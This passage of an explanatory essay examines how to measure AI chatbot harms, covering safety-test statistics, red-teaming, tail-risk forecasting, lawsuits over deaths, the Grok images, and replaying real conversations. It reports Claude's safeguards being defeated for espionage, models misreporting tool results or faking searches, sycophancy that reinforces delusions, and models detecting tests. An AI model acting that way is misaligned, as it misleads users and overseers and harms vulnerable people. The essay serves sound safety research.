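The same formula gives the chance that a model with a known failure rate passes. If it fails once in 1,000 prompts, the chance is

0.999⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.594

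or 59.4%. A developer who ran this test on such a model would see a perfect score more often than not. Kaur gives the chance of a perfect score for other failure rates and test sizes:

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
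| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 prompts. If a model fails once in 100 prompts, a test needs 299 prompts to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. It needs 2,995 prompts if the model fails once in 1,000, and almost 300,000 if it fails once in 100,000.

Kaur argues that critics who call safety tests worthless have gone too far, and a simple calculation supports this for common failures. If a developer thinks a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, with equal probability, then finding no failures on 520 prompts lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result lowers it only to about 44%.

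Very rare failures can require impractically large tests. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as an example of a practical limit. Suppose a test compares two possible failure rates, one twice the other. If the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not halve the odds favouring the higher rate. Some of the failures that would matter most, such as real help with a biological weapon, could be that rare, but Kaur points out that nobody has good estimates of how often they occur.

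Skilled red teamers may do better than a longer list of prompts. In a made-up case, a team gets harmful output from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails against a new model, that failure is about as informative as 4,400 clean answers in a test to distinguish a harmful-output rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000. If the team succeeded equally often against both kinds of model, its failure would provide no information. A developer therefore needs to know how often the team succeeds against models already known to be dangerous or acceptable, because a high attack success rate alone doesn't show how much a failure means.

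These calculations also assume that the prompts are independent. Test sets often contain many versions of one request, and a model that refuses one version tends to refuse the others. If the prompts come in groups of ten similar ones, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, a standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1.9. The 520 prompts then provide about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%.

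### Benchmark prompts and real messages

The 0.57% upper limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. AdvBench consists of harmful requests, so a perfect score on it sets no upper limit on how often a model gives a dangerous answer to an innocent question about salt.

To see how far such tests are from real use, Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 opening messages picked at random from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Software scored how similar the prompts were in wording and, separately, in meaning as a language model represents it. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 by wording and 0.19 by meaning, more than three times the averages of 0.057 and 0.055 between benchmark prompts and real messages.

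Lists of harmful requests would be expected to look narrow beside real messages. A list of recipes probably would too, because people use chatbots for so many things. Kaur also describes the two benchmarks as covering a narrow and partly overlapping range of attacks. Other measures in the same analysis don't fit that description very well, since AdvBench and HarmBench are about as far from each other as from the real messages. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact measurements. Without some reason to think that a model behaves similarly on both kinds of prompt, a perfect score on one doesn't limit how often the model might fail on the other.

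LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly reflects ordinary use, so the comparison also doesn't show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks. A good test of resistance to attack could differ greatly from ordinary use and still closely match what attackers type. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with, and thinks building one matters more than making the existing benchmarks longer.

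Without such a collection, s and a realistic value of a are hard to estimate. Public chat logs contain harmful requests, but Jiang and colleagues filtered such logs to get their roughly 17,000 prompts, so that number doesn't give the share of all messages that are attacks.

Counting the messages that a moderation filter flags wouldn't show how often each kind of failure occurs. The filter may flag a novelist's violent scene or a message from somebody in despair, and miss a polite request for a letter that will be used in a fraud. People whose chats end up in public collections may also behave differently from other users, and serious criminals have a good reason to keep theirs out.

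### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test that records only whether each answer was harmful doesn't show how likely the model was to give a harmful one. If a model refuses two requests, it may have had a one in 100 chance of answering the first and a one in a billion chance of answering the second. Researchers who can estimate those chances can learn from a test even if it produced no harmful answers.

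In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers generated 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the model that did best, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

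Generating 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used a method called *importance sampling*. They altered the model internally to make harmful answers more likely, collected answers from the altered version, and gave each one a weight:

weight = chance that the original model gives this answer ÷ chance that the altered model gives it

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 answers and the altered one once in ten. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts as 0.0001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.001 of a harmful answer, for a total of 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the right rate for the original model, although 500 answers from that model would probably have included no harmful ones. In the real experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain repetition.

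Small changes in wording greatly changed the chance of a harmful answer. The researchers had another model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective. One request to the model Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer in its original wording, but a 19% chance in the riskiest of 25 rewordings. A safe answer to one version of a request is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to the many wordings people use.

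A developer also has to estimate the risk from requests that nobody has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a pattern that helps with this. As the number of requests grows, so does the chance of failure for the riskiest request among them, and it often grows fairly predictably. If Q(n) is that chance for the riskiest request in n, the pattern is roughly

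−log Q(n) = C ÷ nᵏ

where C and k are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten riskiest requests in a small test.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer could then predict harmful answers among a larger number of requests, even if every answer in the test was safe.

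Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on models from 2024, using automatically written requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high because it makes a model look safer than it is. With a simpler method, 72% of forecasts were too low.

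An estimate within a factor of ten is good enough to decide whether a failure needs attention, but an error that large could change which kind of failure is more common in the model of daily failures. In the invented example, changing *a* from 2% to 0.2% reduces the number of failures caused by attacks from 20,000 to 2,000, well below the 10,000 from ordinary use.

The forecasts also assume that future requests will resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues suggest using records of past conversations or a small trial release to get realistic requests, which seems reasonable for ordinary users. Attackers change their requests when the old ones stop working, so the assumption is much less safe for them. The researchers checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas a popular chatbot may receive millions of times as many messages as a test.

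Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts with their own estimates and found them accurate. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the risk from the other 70%. This was probably easier than it sounds, because all the prompts were versions of the same 309 requests. If the researchers split the prompts at random one by one, as their description suggests, most of those in the 70% were rewordings of requests that also appeared in the 30%.

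Neither group has applied its method to a realistic sample of ordinary messages. Jones and colleagues came closest when they forecast how often a model in various everyday roles, such as a medical or sales assistant, would choose a harmful action. Their average error was only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they used multiple-choice questions written by a language model.

Angell and colleagues also estimated how often models respond to harmless questions with flattery or false statements. They used leading questions because a typical safe prompt is very unlikely to cause either problem in the models they tested. They suggest simulating what ordinary users type and estimating failure rates from that. Their method requires access to a model's internal workings, so for most commercial chatbots only the developer could use it.

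## How severe the documented harms are

Even if a developer knew exactly how often each kind of failure occurred, they would still have to decide how bad each one is. For example, a thousand needless refusals may well matter less than one dangerous answer about medicine.

### Four measures of severity

People may call one harm worse than another because its worst single outcome was graver, it affected more people, it cannot be undone, or its victims never chose to use the system. Li and colleagues mention earlier classifications of AI harm that use versions of the first three criteria. Choice matters too, because a user can ignore a chatbot's advice, but someone whose photograph a stranger alters has no similar way to avoid the harm.

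Suppose a chatbot's bad medical advice kills one user, and criminals using cloned voices take $500 from each of 10,000 people, whose banks later refund most of the money.

| Measure | The death | The frauds | Which is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst single outcome | Loss of a life | Loss of $500 | The death |
| People affected | 1 | 10,000 | The frauds |
| Can anyone undo it? | No | Mostly | The death |
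| Did the victim choose to use the system? | Yes | No | The frauds |

Ranking harms by overall severity requires deciding how much each measure of severity counts, and people can reasonably disagree about how many $500 losses are as bad as a death. Researchers often use only some of the measures. When an incident involved more than two harms, Li and colleagues kept the two most severe, judging by the size of the group harmed and how great the harm could be. *RealHarm* rates severity by the damage to the company behind the chatbot.

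### Deaths and delusions

The most serious harms that people attribute to ordinary use appear in lawsuits, whose value as evidence varies widely. A complaint contains one side's allegations. A settlement ends the dispute, usually without establishing whether the allegations were true. A finding is what a court or regulator concludes after examining the evidence.

The best-known settlement involves Character.AI, a service on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed in principle to settle several lawsuits from families whose children had died by suicide or suffered psychological harm, Fortune (2026) reports. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother whose son had died, brought one of the cases. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental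 health harms* (Duffy) reports that the settlement covered four other cases and that Character.AI's two founders were also defendants. Because companies sometimes settle weak claims that would be expensive or embarrassing to fight, the agreement is little evidence about what caused the deaths.

Most of the claims against OpenAI are still unproven. In November 2025, lawyers filed seven suits on behalf of teenagers and adults, with claims including wrongful death and assisted suicide. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025).

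Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide after talking with ChatGPT over three months. His family's lawyers allege that the chatbot, without prompting, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The plaintiffs in the other two suits, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, are both recovering from psychosis that they allege was caused by months of manipulation by ChatGPT.

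Some cases concern medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication.

Governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida was the first US state to do so, in June 2026, and the Canadian province of British Columbia followed in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa alleges ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with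 their parents. The states are using consumer protection laws, so they may be able to win by showing that OpenAI misled the public, without proving what caused any particular death.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect and that it will keep adding safeguards. It also said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity. These figures are relevant to how typical the alleged harms are, but the average can be low even if a small number of teenagers talk to the chatbot for hours.

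### Why cause is hard to prove

Unlike the bromide poisoning, the Habib case has records of the conversations. The boy's father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" (ancient Greek for a flourishing life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Mathias had also written about "the flourishing mind" on the back of a painting. The conversations and his thinking were probably connected, but a word count can't show who introduced the idea or whether he would have lived without the conversations. His family's lawyers say that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. That makes some other explanations less likely, though investigators can easily miss private distress.

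Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he had shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide. His existing illness complicates the claim, because a court would have to separate ChatGPT's effect from harm the illness might have caused anyway.

Statistics are of limited help in determining whether a chatbot contributes to suicides. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and 10 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide in a year without it. Then 10,000 users would die that year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of them would have talked to it about their despair. If the chatbot raised everyone's risk by 1%, it would cause another 100 deaths, which would be very hard to detect among the other 10,000.

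If a chatbot multiplies the risk in some group by R, the share of that group's deaths that would not otherwise have happened is

(R − 1) ÷ R

For R = 1.5, the share is a third. A civil court normally asks whether something more likely than not caused a harm. Without further evidence, the answer for any single death in this group would be no, even though the chatbot had caused many deaths. The answer would change only if R exceeded 2. Trials like the four-week study of 981 ChatGPT users are far too small to estimate R. The plaintiffs therefore depend heavily on the content of their particular conversations.

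On December 1, 2026, KQED reported that families did not yet know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. A San Francisco court is coordinating many of their cases.

### Violence against other people

The largest death toll in these lawsuits comes from a February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a rural Canadian town. The attacker killed eight people and wounded dozens more, most of them children. The Guardian (2026) reports 30 lawsuits on behalf of victims, who allege that ChatGPT induced the shooter to carry out the attack.

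OpenAI faces a similar claim over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The company argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI also says in its defense that ChatGPT gave only factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage anything illegal, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

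The point about public sources concerns uplift. If it is right, the shooter could have got the same facts elsewhere. But it doesn't address the allegation that a chatbot strengthened someone's wish to kill, so OpenAI also needs to deny any encouragement.

These cases are hard to classify. A case is malicious use if the user had already decided on violence, but the failure began in ordinary use if a troubled person started with innocent conversations and the chatbot helped turn them towards violence. Either way, the victims had no say in whether the attacker used ChatGPT.

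### The Grok images

The clearest large-scale example of malicious use without a jailbreak began in late December 2025. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had a public account on the social network X, where users could ask it to alter photographs. Many used simple text requests to get it to undress women and children or put them in sexual positions, and Grok posted the results publicly.

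Interest grew sharply on December 31, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes two estimates of how many were sexual.

| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
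|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 | A random sample of 20,000 |
| Who was counted | Women | Women, men and children |
| Share found to be sexual | At least 41% | About 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | Just over 3 million |

The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and then people checked a selection. The Center, a non-profit that researches online hate, found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. It calculated its totals from 4.6 million images over a slightly longer period, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains. For children, that gives

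101 ÷ 20,000 × 4,600,000 ≈ 23,000

Chance in drawing the sample could move this figure to anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, so the order of magnitude is fairly secure.

The totals for adults are harder to interpret. The Center counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear, which would include one like Musk's of himself. As far as the published descriptions show, neither estimate separated consensual images from nonconsensual ones. Both are also counts of pictures rather than victims, and the number of people depicted in Grok's images is unknown. In 2023, the deepfake forum Mr. Deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, or about 11 each.

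Even with generous allowances for these problems, a very large number of people suffered something they had not agreed to. The harm was also difficult to undo, partly because nobody can recall the copies that other people saved. On January 15, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still online, and some images remained accessible after X had removed the posts.

X limited image requests to paying users on January 8, which greatly reduced the number of images. It later stopped its Grok account from producing pictures of real people in revealing clothing, but the restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website. Reuters found Grok still generating sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In October, Britain's media regulator,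 Ofcom, moved its investigation of X to the stage where it decides whether the company broke the law.

xAI has sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, while other plaintiffs blame xAI itself (Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). Jess Asato, a British member of parliament whom Grok depicted in sexualised images, wants a court to make the company build permanent safeguards, as Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, reports. Both the users and the company could be responsible, of course. But the fall in images after January 8 suggests that much of the harm was within the company's power to prevent.

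In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) argues that existing European law should have caught the problem. Large platforms must assess the risks of their services, but X did not assess Grok as a risk in any of its three annual reports. In one, it called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in December 2026, though Vergnolle questions whether new rules help when regulators don't enforce the old ones.

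Unlike with the images, the main loss from deepfake fraud is usually money, which victims sometimes recover. The sums can be very large. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues.

### Attackers who defeated safeguards

The best evidence that someone defeated a safeguard usually comes from the AI company, which has the attacker's prompts. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had got past Claude's safeguards and used it for espionage. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, although Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented its findings.

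Outsiders can't easily assess the harm because Anthropic did not name the victims or put a value on their losses. Stolen secrets can't be made secret again, but there was no report of physical injury. Hackers also did harm in April 2026 when they tricked Meta's support chatbot into resetting Instagram passwords, though a company can normally return an account to its owner.

Company reports on misuse cover only the attackers the company caught. A careful attacker, or one running an open model on a private computer, won't appear in them. A company may also find it easier to publish a case where it stopped a foreign spy than one where its product hurt a customer.

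### Worst case against realised harm

The documented harms look quite different on the four measures.

| Harm | Worst single outcome | People affected | Can anyone undo it? | Did the victims choose to use the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and delusions in the chatbot suits | Death, with the cause in dispute | Dozens of suits, true number unknown | Not the deaths | Mostly yes, but some were children |
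| Grok images | Sexualised images of children | Unknown, from millions of images | Only partly | No |
| Arup fraud | Loss of about $25 million | One company | Only if someone recovers the money | No |
| Espionage with Claude | Theft of confidential data | A small number of organisations | No | No |

No documented harm from defeated safeguards is as grave as a death. Those who think attacks matter most worry about harms that haven't happened, such as a terrorist using a model to make a biological weapon. They argue that a harm's expected size is its probability multiplied by its magnitude, so a large enough magnitude can outweigh a tiny probability.

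Suppose, using invented numbers, that such an attack would kill a million people and that ordinary use kills 20 people a year. If the attack has a one in 10,000 chance of happening in any year, its expected toll is 100 deaths a year, and attacks are the bigger problem. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is one death a year, and ordinary use is the bigger problem. The dispute is therefore largely about a probability that nobody knows to within a factor of 100. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, which found that experts disagree widely about how much AI adds to biological risk.

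The lack of any catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. By the same reasoning as for a test with no failures, three years without a catastrophe would show, with 95% confidence, only that a constant yearly risk was below 63%. Uplift trials are more informative. The trial in which AI models gave novices no significant help with laboratory biology lowers the estimated risk from novices using mid-2025 models, but it doesn't show how much newer models would help or how much a trained biologist would gain.

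Vaccaro and colleagues prefer false alarms to missed dangers, and this preference makes most sense when nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days and could learn from the mistake. A developer that fixes a model after a pandemic can't expect to limit the damage in the same way.

Li and colleagues accept that planning for existential risks needs some investment, but they want developers and regulators to deal with harms that have already happened and will probably continue. The evidence for this view is more direct, but its strength varies a lot. The Grok images certainly exist, while the number of deaths that chatbots have caused is uncertain. If most of the plaintiffs are right about what caused the deaths, ordinary use is already killing people, and waiting for proof in each case would lead to more deaths. If most are wrong, the strongest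 evidence of present harm comes from malicious use, which weakens the case for giving priority to ordinary users.

### When small losses add up

Ordinary use can also do a great deal of harm without any single grave outcome. OpenAI says 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. If one in 1,000 of them wasted an hour because of a poor answer, the total would be 230,000 hours a week, or about 12 million a year. If each of them also spent $20 on something useless, the cost would be about $240 million a year. Hardly any of them would complain, and no incident database would record these losses.

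Whether such a total is comparable to a grave harm depends on the kind of loss. Money adds up fairly well, since $20 from each of 12 million people could pay for a lot of medical care. Time adds up less convincingly. An hour from each of 12 million people comes to about 17 human lifetimes, but few people would let 17 strangers die to prevent that loss.

Small losses are more serious when they fall repeatedly on the same person. A teenager who spends slightly less time with friends every week may lose a great deal over two years. Small losses to many people can also add up to damage something they share. Li and colleagues warn that present harms may accumulate into more severe ones, including damage to democracy. Giving a few thousand voters the wrong deadline would make little difference if they were spread across a country, but it could change the result of a close local election if they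 all lived in one district.

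## Using each source to test the others

Many small losses never reach a database, a court or a developer, and someone who studies only one source can't tell how much it leaves out. Comparing it with a second source can reveal some of what is missing.

### Three lists of risks

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers warn about with the risks that researchers write about and the harms that have happened. The developers' warnings came from *model cards* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. These are short documents that describe a model and its limits. The researchers' concerns came from the MIT Risk Repository, which lists 967 risks from 43 earlier frameworks, and the harms came from 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

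In July 2024 Hugging Face had 461,181 model cards. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained no real information, usually because the developer hadn't filled in the template. The rest mentioned 37,401 risks, or 2,863 after duplicates were removed.

GPT-4o sorted the developers' warnings and the incidents into the repository's seven categories. The table gives the five categories that developers mentioned least.

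| Category | Developers' warnings | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxic content (44% of warnings, against 27% of incidents) and technical failures (37% against 24%). Their biggest gap was malicious use, whose share of incidents was more than five times its share of warnings. Relevant warnings were often too vague to help. For example, the card for one video-generation model warned that the model "outputs realistic faces".

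Rao and colleagues think researchers overlook malicious use too, but a difference between 17% and 22% is weak evidence for that. People labelled the researchers' risks, while GPT-4o labelled the incidents. In a check, GPT-4o also labelled the researchers' risks and put 32 under malicious use that people had put in other categories, so the difference in labelling could explain part of the gap.

The mismatch is clearer for attacks on AI systems. Attacks and security weaknesses made up 6% of researchers' risks but only 1% of incidents, while leaks of private information made up 6% of risks and 7% of incidents. Because the incidents come mostly from news reports, the comparison can't show whether researchers worry too much about attacks or attacks rarely reach the news.

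The developers' percentages also count repeats, so a warning that a thousand people copied counts a thousand times. Two lists could each have misinformation as 10% of their entries and still have no failures in common.

### What young people's chats added

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth*, looked for individual risks instead of comparing percentages. They read 30,305 Reddit posts and comments, then 153 incidents from the two hand-edited databases, then 344 chat logs from 11 young people. They added each new risk to a single list, which grew to 84.

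Reddit was especially useful for finding harms that build up over time. Teenagers described giving up homework and hobbies for a chatbot, or grieving when an update changed a companion's personality. The databases added incidents that harmed someone other than the user, such as a student making fake nude images of about 50 classmates. They also contained problems that users could hardly have noticed, such as a company training its models on children's photographs.

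The chat logs contained replies that a user might never think to report. In one, a chatbot assured a young user that a lie would work. In another, a character in a role-play dismissed the user's refusal of physical contact. Yu and colleagues found one risk, chatbots exploiting a young person's developmental vulnerability, only in the logs. Explicit content appeared in all three sources.

The logs come from only 11 people, so a risk that appears only in them could reflect one person's unusual chats. They still show what complaints and news stories can miss. Collecting them required consent from every participant and from the parents of those under 18.

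### Estimating what nobody has found

If researchers record which failures two sources share, they can try to estimate how many neither source has found. Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. The share of marked fish in the second catch suggests what share of all the fish they caught the first time. The formula is

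N ≈ n₁n₂ ÷ m

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches, m is the number of fish in both, and N is the estimated total.

In an invented example, users find 60 types of AI failure, testers find 80, and 12 types are on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 80 ÷ 12 = 400 types. Users and testers have found 60 + 80 − 12 = 128 of them, which leaves an estimated 272 undiscovered.

The formula assumes that users are equally likely to find a failure whether or not testers find it. This is probably false for AI. Suppose there are 200 types of failure, of which 100 arise in everyday use and 100 mostly under attack. Users find 50 of the everyday types and 10 of the others, while testers find 10 of the everyday types and 70 of the others. If the overlap within each group is random, both find 50 × 10 ÷ 100 = 5 everyday types and 10 × 70 ÷ 100 = 7 others. The counts are again 60 for users, 80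 for testers and 12 for both, so the formula still gives 400, twice the true total.

Publicity has the opposite effect. Suppose the press has covered 50 types of failure and ignored 1,100. Users find 20 of the covered types and 40 of the others, and testers find 25 and 55. They share 20 × 25 ÷ 50 = 10 covered types and 40 × 55 ÷ 1,100 = 2 others. The totals are the same as before, with 60 types found by users, 80 by testers, and 12 by both.

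| How users and testers search | True number of types | Found | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| In different places | 200 | 128 | 72 |
| Independently | 400 | 128 | 272 |
| Both follow publicity | 1,150 | 128 | 1,022 |

The numbers 60, 80 and 12 don't determine which row is right. Software engineers have versions of the method that make weaker assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes some that allow some bugs to be easier to find than others, or some testers to be better at finding them. These versions may not help with failures that are easy for users to find but hard for testers.

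*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that the method also needs a count of the defects that both inspectors found. For AI, somebody has to decide which findings match. For example, a user might complain that a chatbot called a bad business plan brilliant, and a tester might report that it agreed with a false claim about vaccines. Somebody would have to judge whether those are the same type of failure. A strict judge who accepted only 6 of the 12 matches would get an estimate of 800 types, while a lenient one who found 24 would get 200.

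Counts from different sources would be easier to compare if people agreed on definitions beforehand. Mengesha and colleagues propose that anyone counting incidents first specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. People would still have to agree on how broad a type of failure should be.

Another method needs only one source. *STADS* (2018) applies the *Good-Turing estimate*, which ecologists use for undiscovered species, to software testing. The simplest form of the estimate divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 1,000 complaints include 30 types that only one person reported, the chance that the next complaint describes a new type is about 3%.

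The estimate is a forecast of complaints, and many failures never lead to one. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) points out that a bug report doesn't record how many users encountered the bug. If people enjoy being flattered, the estimate could fall to almost zero while flattery remained very common.

### Turning failures into repeatable tests

Developers can also use what they learn from one source to improve another. Examples include WeAudit and the sycophancy tests OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update. OpenAI keeps sets of "Challenging Prompts", real messages that made earlier models misbehave, and runs them on new models.

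*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, all at OpenAI, 2026) tests how well these sets predict behaviour after release. It examines 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in seven, about as often as a coin toss.

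Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the share of unsafe answers to the test prompts about non-violent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% to zero, but the rate in real use fell only from about 13 to about 11 per 100,000 replies. A test made from old failures can show whether those failures have come back, but a developer can fix all of them and leave many similar ones in place.

Many complaints are also hard to turn into tests, because a developer needs the exact conversation, which may be very private.

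### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues tested another approach, in which a new model answers a broad sample of real messages before its release. They took past conversations, cut each one off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. If somebody had asked an older model how to replace table salt after several messages about diet, the new model would receive the same messages and answer that question. A grading program checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same program measured how often each kind occurred in real use.

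The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. Replay was right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for the Challenging Prompts. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents as true something its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
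| Misstates or invents results from its tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Encourages emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Gives unsafe help with suicide or self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Helps with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Helps with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |

Replay predicted the threefold rise in false claims about tools but missed the rise in emotional dependence. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator and behaved as if it had searched for something. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the real ChatGPT, and they have since fixed some of those differences.

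Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 worked about as well as replay on average, because many of the rates barely changed. Replay did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rates changed a lot, and a developer most needs to know about those 11. Replay could also have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, but the researchers established this only after the release.

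The measurements from real use are valuable in themselves because companies rarely publish base rates. GPT-5.4 was about 12 times as likely to present something as true against its own reasoning as it was to help with violent and non-violent wrongdoing combined. That comparison ignores severity, and the grading program makes mistakes. The sample also left out temporary chats and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Careful criminals may well be more common there, so the rates for wrongdoing could be too low.

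Replay also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested, which matters because a model may behave differently when it does. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

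A replay of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Old messages are also a poor guide to the next attack. Replay produces only one new reply, so it can't show how a user would respond to the new model over several weeks.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that change. Giving an unreleased agent access to a live database could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore had a language model imitate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. When the imitating model had access to copies of the code and past tool results, another model could hardly tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

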